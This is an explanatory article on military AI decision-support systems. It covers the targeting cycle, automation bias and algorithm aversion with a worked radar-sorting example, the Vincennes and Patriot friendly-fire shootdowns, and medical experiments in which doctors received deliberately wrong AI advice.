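# Military AI decision aids: how doctrine, accountability and training shape whether their recommendations are used

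## What a military decision aid does and how people misjudge its advice

A military decision aid, or decision support system, is software that gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation but does not itself carry out the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes three uses: filtering and flagging data, predicting events such as enemy troop movements, and recommending actions such as a strike on a target. The idea is old, but interest has revived because newer versions use machine learning and large language models to combine many streams of data. One such system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which US military staffs use to find targets and plan strikes.

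The person using a decision aid still makes the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have escaped close scrutiny because policymakers presume this arrangement keeps human judgment intact. Whether it does depends on what the person does with the advice. A force can influence that through its doctrine (the official written principles and procedures by which it plans and fights), its training, and its accountability chain (the people and bodies who must explain a decision and can be corrected or punished for it).

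### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. If its software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, the weapon attacks the bus, whereas the same error in a decision aid does harm only if a person acts on it. Autonomous weapons also operate only at the point of attack, while decision aids are used at nearly every stage of planning. Blanchard and Bruun think, however, that using them to set a campaign's overall goals is still mostly an aspiration.

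The boundary between a decision aid and an autonomous weapon depends on settings as much as on hardware. In the manual mode of the US Patriot air defence missile, the system selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator, so a crew can turn a decision aid into an autonomous weapon by changing mode. Written rules still tend to treat the two differently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, for example, read the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons as not covering decision aids.

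### One recommendation, from data to strike

The targeting cycle is the staff process of finding and checking a target, approving and carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. The US version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, which overlap and repeat. Suppose software flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition store.

A commander first issues guidance on which kinds of target matter. The software then combines satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a scenario in which an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to nearby civilians. If the software flags a warehouse, the analyst can easily drop it at this stage, and has a better view of the raw material than most people later in the process.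 But the aid is meant to save the analyst the work of opening every image. Nothing prompts the analyst to look at a second warehouse that the software failed to flag.

If the analyst nominates the warehouse, the staff open an electronic folder for it, and two checks follow. The first, vetting, is an optional review by intelligence agencies of what the place is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting everything would take analysts away from the risky cases. An unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. In the second, validation, a board or similar body decides whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, against whom and on whose authority force may be used. The board can refuse the target. Staffs also keep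 a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Because reviewers work from the folder, they can follow the procedure correctly and still approve the wrong building if the folder is out of date or the no-strike list has a gap. According to a Pentagon manual publicised by Aftergood (2016) in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, careless work at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

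Next, specialists match a munition to the building, and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement and can object, but the commander makes the decision. The Joint Chiefs do not allow commanders to base that decision on a casualty estimate alone, and they send the most sensitive cases to the secretary of defense or the president.

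The commander then approves, rejects or amends the list of targets. The staff have already condensed each folder into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan based on those briefs. The commander, who has the most power to stop the strike, may therefore see less of the evidence for it than anyone else involved.

During the attack, planners and crews must confirm that the target still matters and that they have located it accurately, and they can cancel the attack. A crew may have a live picture of the warehouse, which nobody earlier in the process had, but they can tell little from a picture of the roof about what is underneath. Afterwards, assessment can prevent a second strike and correct the records. It will expose a bad recommendation only if somebody checks what was in the building as well as whether the bomb hit it.

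The process can take weeks or much less than a day. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour for targets that appear during operations, but accept less detail. In the Rosen and Anderson-Samways scenario, the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The only munition available has a larger blast. The commander and the lawyer must now use a new estimate from the same software to weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians.

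### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the analyst nominates the warehouse although the images show delivery vans and a shop sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who lets an aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounded, though the altimeter showed a different altitude from the flight plan.

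In a 1992 simulator study, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and three quarters of the pilots complied. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automation tripled the error rate but did not account for all of the errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues count accepting a machine's wrong answer as bias only when the person had contrary evidence within reach. They call the bias weak when the person never looks at that evidence, which resembles negligence, and strong when the person looks at it and defers to the aid anyway. They would also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. On a military staff, if reviewers have no time to examine the evidence, the fault therefore lies with whoever set the pace.

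Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is likely to be better than one's own judgment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out that the absence of automation bias does not by itself produce aversion. A force wants calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence lets users tell.

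### A worked example

In a hypothetical example of how these failures trade off, an operator must sort 1,000 radar contacts into hostile and civilian. The operator alone is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 720 contacts and both are wrong on 20. Only the aid is right on 180, and only the operator is right on 80.

Only the 260 disagreements are open to influence. Let *a* be the share of the 180 in which the operator adopts the aid's correct answer, and *b* the share of the 80 in which the operator adopts its wrong one. Then

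correct answers = 720 + 180*a* + 80(1 − *b*) = 800 + 180*a* − 80*b*.

| How the operator treats disagreements | *a* | *b* | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Obeys the aid | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Reviews each case, with some skill | 0.5 | 0.1 | 882 |
| Reviews each case perfectly | 1 | 0 | 980 |

The operator in the third row judges advice fairly well, adopting right answers at five times the rate of wrong ones, but still does worse than someone who accepts every recommendation. The operator's review corrects 72 contacts that the aid had wrong but introduces errors on 90 that it had right. When the operator and the aid disagree, the aid is right in 180 of 260 cases, so a reviewer must reject wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate of right advice to do better than accepting everything. This operator rejects 90% of wrong advice and 50% of right advice,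 a ratio of 1.8.

A 2024 analysis of many experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but often do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better (cited in Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*).

The assumption of independent mistakes overstates the value of review, because a second opinion is useful to the extent that it rests on different evidence. A board that works from the same outdated folder as the software will tend to be wrong about the same buildings. In the extreme case, where the operator would also have missed every contact that the aid gets wrong, the best possible score falls from 980 to 900, and review can only lower the score.

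### What a very accurate aid does to its user

Obeying a 90% aid does well, but making the aid more accurate can also make people more prone to automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review of experiments, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. In the example, this means a higher *b*. A plausible reason is that people stop checking an aid after watching it succeed for weeks, but stay alert when they see it make mistakes.

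Kahn and colleagues take the finding to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the comparison was between steady and changeable performance and did not vary average accuracy alone. Lyell and Coiera also call the literature fragmented, and few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition. Their other main result was that the bias appeared even when people had a single task, typically a diagnosis that took a lot of work to verify. This result may matter more for targeting, because checking a target folder also takes a lot of work.

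More bias does not always lead to more mistakes. People who blindly follow an aid that is right 99% of the time get 990 out of 1,000 answers correct, which is better than perfect review of the 90% aid. The experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* is consistent with this. On difficult tasks, people scored higher with a reliable aid than with an unreliable one or none, while the unreliable aid gave no detectable gain over working unaided. On easy tasks, the aids made no difference to accuracy. The 99% aid's ten remaining errors are still a problem because people have stopped checking for them.

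### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting correct answers treats every mistake alike, so it doesn't show whether an operator risks firing on an airliner or letting an attacker through.

Suppose that 500 of the contacts are hostile and 500 civilian, and that the operator and the aid are equally accurate on both. An operator who always follows the aid then labels 50 civilians hostile and 50 attackers civilian. The operator who scored 882 by reviewing the aid's labels makes 118 mistakes, whichever labels they doubt more. The number of civilians labelled hostile can be as low as 10 if they mainly doubt "hostile" labels, or as high as 108 if they mainly doubt "civilian" labels.

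The first of those reviewers gives fewer right answers than the obedient operator but wrongly condemns only one fifth as many civilians. If one wrongly condemned civilian counts as much as *k* missed attackers, the obedient operator's weighted errors total 50*k* + 50 and the reviewer's total 10*k* + 108, so the reviewer does better when *k* is above 1.45. A warship captain under missile attack might set *k* below that, but a staff with days to choose buildings in a town would surely set it far higher.

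Experiments with target recognition aids also show that average accuracy can hide how an aid affects people's judgments. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people averaged 81% correct with an aid that gave few false alarms and 82% with one that gave many. But their readiness to report a target shifted between the two aids, by an amount that depended on whether the experimenters had told them which way the aid was biased. In one of their two blocks without any aid, they averaged 84%.

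### What could move *a* and *b*

Doctrine can treat the two labels differently. A rule that nobody may act on "hostile" without a second, independent source lowers *b* where a mistake kills civilians. It also lowers *a*, because some correct warnings will not be confirmed in time, but a force can choose to accept that. Doctrine also sets how much time reviewers get and which targets receive a closer look. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staffs may use an aid.

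The effect of accountability is harder to predict. An operator who must justify accepting a recommendation has a reason to open the folder, which should lower *b*. But people tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, so an operator who fears an inquiry may reject sound advice to attack, which would lower *a* too. Telling people that they are responsible may do very little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which that reminder did not help, but showing separate ratings instead of one overall score did. Keeping records might do more. CSET wants units to document software flaws and user mistakes. If they also logged good advice that was wrongly rejected, a force could estimate *a* as well as *b*.

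Of doctrine, accountability and training, only training could plausibly lead operators to accept more of an aid's correct recommendations and fewer of its incorrect ones, because it can teach them which cases the aid gets wrong. CSET recommends formal examinations for anyone who uses an aid in lethal operations. But people who have seen an algorithm err often discount it afterwards, even when it demonstrably outperforms them, so a course made up only of the aid's failures could lead operators to accept fewer recommendations of both kinds.

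## Two air defence systems: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In each case software tracked the target and people could have stopped the missile. Writers on military AI often cite these shootdowns as cases of people misjudging a machine's advice, but they disagree about whether the Vincennes crew trusted the system too much or too little.

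The ship's combat system, Aegis, connects a long-range radar to computers, missile launchers and the displays in the combat information centre. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's computers, which had recorded the airliner's flight second by second. The tapes could not show what Captain Will Rogers and his closest advisers had displayed on their own consoles.

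### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The US Navy was protecting tankers in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark in 1987, revised rules of engagement allowed captains to fire before being fired on. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship was fighting the boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late.

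| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47–06:48 | New aircraft 47 nautical miles away, climbing, with transponder code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; the identification supervisor checks the airline timetable | Directs the fight with the gunboats |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | "Possible F-14"; a crew member types "F-14" onto the large display | Learns of a possible threat |
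| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare adviser reports an inbound F-14 to the task force commander; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner | Raises a hand to acknowledge the officer; gets approval to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft does not turn away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Radio warnings go unanswered | Holds fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | The aircraft is descending and speeding up | Decides to fire |
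| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | The aircraft is still descending | Turns the firing key |

Two false reports reached the captain: that the aircraft had sent an F-14's code, and that it was descending towards the ship.

The code came from a misread signal from a transponder, which answers radio queries with a code. The Airbus sent only a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use. Military aircraft can also send Mode II codes, and the ship's intelligence linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor, who queried transponders through a separate indicator, selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The indicator kept reading signals from around the airfield as the Airbus flew away, because the operator had to move the area it read by hand. Radio signals were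 travelling unusually far that day, so the code 1100 that appeared probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the ship's decision-makers, queried the Airbus again and got only a Mode III code, but still became convinced that it was an F-14.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the same coordinator began to report that it was losing height, and by some accounts was shouting. Fogarty's team never fully explained this. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of an attack unconsciously bends the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, though perhaps only because the coordinator had said so. Another crew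 member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched that of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The large display could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted to check it had to read a number on a console. A console was directly in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser, who did not look at it and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Captain Rogers was watching the gunboats and routinely left the air readouts to the operators.

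### Did Aegis identify the aircraft?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. They cite an earlier CSET study, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), in which Aegis is described as identifying a civilian aircraft in ascent. Crootof (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. In her account, Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and the crew deferred to the system despite contrary data.

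Neither account matches the investigation's findings. Aegis tracked the aircraft but did not identify its type. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do so. An operator entered the label "unknown, assumed enemy", and a crew member typed the "F-14" tag after hearing the supervisor's announcement. The crew therefore had no machine identification of the aircraft, as either an airliner or a fighter, to accept or reject.

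Kahn and colleagues are closer to the truth about the altitude. The system had the right figure throughout, but the crew acted on a wrong one. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's command system, which is a fair reason to say the crew made too little use of it. But aversion means rejecting advice, and the people who mattered never looked at the system's altitude figure. If the false report of a descent had come from software rather than a colleague, their conduct would count as the weak kind of automation bias, in which a person leaves contrary evidence unexamined.

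The correct data also did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every type of transponder code and follow airline routes. Crootof cites the aircraft's size as an example of hard data that the crew ignored, since a fighter is half as big as an airliner. But the ship's radar operators could not tell the size of a contact.

Crootof has a point about the display, though. After someone had typed "F-14" onto the large screen, a colleague's guess looked like part of the system's own picture. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the entry amounted to a positive, authoritative identification. The guess was based on an indicator that misled its operator. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accident to the way the military acquires and develops software, and Fogarty's proposed fixes lend this some support. He asked the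 Navy to consider showing altitude on the large display and to find a way to make the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft. Fogarty also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but that design may have suited the open ocean better than a narrow strait full of airliners.

### Would correct reports have stopped the missile?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report, that the aircraft was diving towards the ship, might have been pivotal. Crowe thought neither false report was critical. He reasoned that without the F-14 tag the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could have used a civilian code or none, he argued, and could also have attacked from 13,000 feet.

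Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and Crist estimated that the real decision took less than one minute. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision.

Even so, Crowe probably understates the effect of the reports. Rogers had approval to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. He was still weighing evidence at that point, and might have waited longer if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because of its course and the absence of radar emissions. His decision was easier, because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

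Crowe's argument does show how much depended on the starting label, which came from a written rule. A fuller release of the Department of Defense investigation includes Crist's order to correct task force guidance under which crews labelled "all" tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The guidance put the burden of proof on the airliner, which had few ways to meet it. The ship broadcast its warnings on military and international distress frequencies. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the international frequency. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Rogers nevertheless counted the airliner's silence as a sign of hostile intent.

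Experience could have reinforced the label. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the task force challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. More than 1,700 commercial flights crossed the region in one week that July. Airliners made up much of the traffic but almost none of the aircraft challenged, so a crew could easily come to expect any aircraft it challenged to be military.

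### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, can shoot down aircraft and missiles. It is a decision aid in semi-automatic mode and an autonomous weapon in automatic mode, although a person can still stop it from firing.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the best inside account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army turned to him after the 2003 shootdowns. He recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where software is more likely to misidentify objects. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use the automatic mode.

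Ballistic missiles changed that, because intercepting one is too fast and complex for a person to take part at each step. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. He thinks the apparent success against the Scuds nevertheless made the Army complacent. Patriot's developers and trainers did not act on his warnings in 1992. By 2002, according to the CSET study, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

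In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but units could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that one of the two aircraft Patriot shot down was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. Hawley connects the F/A-18 with a false ballistic missile track, so the Tornado must have been the one mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

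After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the software in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare for a possible launch. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

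The new safeguard depended on everyone knowing that "ready" now meant "fire". A person took the last step before the launch without meaning to authorise it, so this case is poor evidence that people trust recommendations too much. It is better evidence that a force can add a human step to the launch process without ensuring that anyone decides to fire.

It is less clear which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. The CSET study reports that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in "some of the incidents" and that an operator confirmed the wrong target. Since Hawley says the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, this would have to mean the Tornado. But Hawley also describes the standby rule as a way for units to remain in automatic mode, which suggests that they were already using it. If an operator did confirm the Tornado as a target, that was a commission error,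 whereas if the system fired by itself, the Patriot crew failed to stop it.

The Defense Science Board's public summary omits how many seconds the crews had and how experienced they were, and the full report is classified. Hawley says that the Army had not prepared its crews to supervise automatic operations. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The CSET study reports criticism that the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment.

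### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot units also hit two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. The share was this high because there were so few enemy missiles to engage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot units engaged a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,500 sorties. Halving that rate would still have made one engagement in ten a mistake.

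These numbers also help explain why the crews trusted Patriot. Nine of the eleven targets it engaged were real missiles, and commanders feared that the missiles might carry chemical warheads. A crew with no time to check could reasonably have fired on those odds. The useful remedy was to improve the odds, or to give the crew a quick way to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

Patriot's crews had little help of that kind. The transponder mode meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Links with other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The task force also criticised the largely automatic operating protocol, which relied on operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in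 Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft also made an identification error, firing on a Patriot battery that they believed to be an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which bombed a radar in response.

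### How the two services organised the job

According to the CSET study, Aegis and Patriot both allow manual identification, automatic identification with manual firing, and fully automatic firing that a person can halt. The study argues that the Army built an organisation biased towards the system, while the Navy built one biased towards the human.

On the Vincennes, people decided whether to fire. Several sailors helped to identify an aircraft, the captain's adviser passed on their conclusions, and the captain, Rogers, turned the firing key himself after the task force commander had agreed. These steps were not independent checks, because the adviser accepted the coordinator's word, Rogers trusted the adviser, and the commander, a rear admiral on another ship, trusted Rogers. The admiral had no usable live data link and could not have checked the report. The four people involved in the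 decision had only one source for the false report that the aircraft was descending. In Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, the software could fire without a human decision, and the crew could only intervene.

Certification did not guarantee competence on the Vincennes. Rogers had certified all his officers for their posts, although the one coordinating the ship's own air defence had not completed the qualification. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer from that post to a seat beside his own. The move made sense for the Gulf, but Crist thought it removed a second check on the operators' reports. The officer beside Rogers also had to handle radio reports on both the air and surface fights. The CSET study gives no comparable record of how the Army certified the Patriot crews.

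The Vincennes crew had trained hard against missiles, small boats and aircraft, and in one exercise had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. The ship missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it deployed early. How much that mattered is unclear, because Fogarty still judged the training adequate, and the adviser who failed to check the altitude had served on the ship for five years. But Fogarty wanted future missile exercises to include drones flying like airliners, close to simulated hostile targets.

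Part of the CSET study's evidence for the Navy's scepticism towards machines is a manual's warning that transponder equipment may malfunction. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the crew had learned. The same passage tells sailors to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come, so sailors who distrust a machine may be more likely to fire.

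The comparison cannot show which service's approach is safer. Rogers faced an aircraft that approached for seven minutes, while the Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which may leave a person no time to act. The Army may therefore prefer automatic mode more because of its mission than because of its culture. The study also selects each system's disasters and does not count the times crews correctly fired or held fire.

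The comparison shows that forces with similar equipment can fail in different ways. On the Vincennes, false reports from people displaced good data. With Patriot, a wrong classification or a false track led to a launch because the people supervising the system did not stop it. Hawley's history is a closer test of doctrine because it follows one service and one system. The Army went from advising against automatic mode to making it the default, and the shootdowns followed. But the Army also gave Patriot a new mission against ballistic missiles over the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of doctrine.

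### Who answered, and what changed

President Reagan called the Iran Air shootdown "a proper defensive action" in a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty later recommended that nobody be disciplined. Crist rejected this and sent the air-warfare adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to ensure that the information passed to the captain was accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named the adviser as Commander Lustig.

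Crowe asked for the letter to be withdrawn because he did not consider the adviser culpable and thought publicity had defeated the purpose of what should have been private advice. The secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, agreed, so the only penalty for failing to check the altitude ended after two weeks.

In the Patriot case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had failed to stop the engagement after the missile was launched. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was using hindsight to judge someone who had acted as the Army trained its crews to act. In both cases, someone in the middle of the accountability chain was blamed. The investigators also found fault with decisions made higher up, namely the order to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy and the choice of automatic mode for skies full of friendly aircraft. Neither the censure nor the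 proposed reprimand was directed at the people responsible for those decisions.

The Navy's remedies did not change the rules of engagement. Besides changes to the displays, Fogarty asked for better training on the transponder equipment, a stronger air-defence post on the Vincennes, and the removal of radio duties from the captain's adviser. Crowe wanted officers to confirm important reports that arrived just before the firing point, such as a report of a descent, and wanted displays to separate crucial information from the rest. Carlucci sent the report to the Navy to act on these recommendations.

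For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended fixing the transponder mode, improving links between air defence systems and giving aircraft safe return corridors. It also wanted a protocol that gave operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But such a protocol helps only if crews have the time and skill to use it. Fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that the Army still did not fully grasp how much Patriot's crowded airspace differed from the conditions engineers had designed the system's automatic logic for.

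## What doctors do when a clinical decision aid is wrong

The shootdowns show how air defence crews went wrong, but not how often crews make such mistakes, because nobody counted the times that a crew rightly trusted or doubted its equipment. In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often shows what a patient had, so researchers can collect old cases with known answers, deliberately attach wrong advice to some of them and count how many doctors follow it. Dozens of doctors can judge the same case, and no patient is harmed.

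Some of these experiments also measure the rates from the radar example at which people who disagree with an aid adopt its right answers (*a*) and its wrong answers (*b*).

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

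| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the decision aid's suggestion was right, the readers' experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the more experienced readers did much better, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the mammograms. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

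The middle column does not show how well the radiologists read unaided. Correct suggestions probably helped them, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines that help with the harm from wrong suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on clinical AI, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and made 12 errors in 40 cases, far more than systems in clinical use make. Sánchez also notes that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it is not a reliable guide to how often that happens.

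In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the results do not show that experts are immune to the AI's false alarms.

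Both experiments measured commission errors. A 2026 eye-tracking study tested for omission errors by having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers spent less time looking at those cancers. An analyst may neglect an unflagged warehouse in the same way. The researchers deliberately chose examinations with many AI errors, so this drop in detection, too, is probably larger than it would be in routine screening.

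### Unsafe doses and flawed diagnoses

Doctors in a simulated intensive care ward did much better. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians worked with a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI's doses then appeared on a screen. The researchers had invented these doses and made them dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. The physicians could then change their own doses, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses.

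The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the times they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Safe recommendations were twice as common, so about four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe.

Several features of the experiment made the unsafe advice easier to catch. The doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have led physicians to stop more of them. The physicians had about seven minutes per patient and were under no time pressure. The researchers had also told them that the AI had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively.

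For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. However, in an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice worsened physicians' diagnoses by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. That result is consistent with what happened on the Vincennes, where the false advice came from a colleague.

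Qazi, Ali and colleagues found a less comforting result in a randomised trial of written diagnosis with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

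The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The two groups ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because only three of the second group's six cases contained it. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the score on each by about 28 points. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so there was no untrained group for measuring whether the course reduced the harm.

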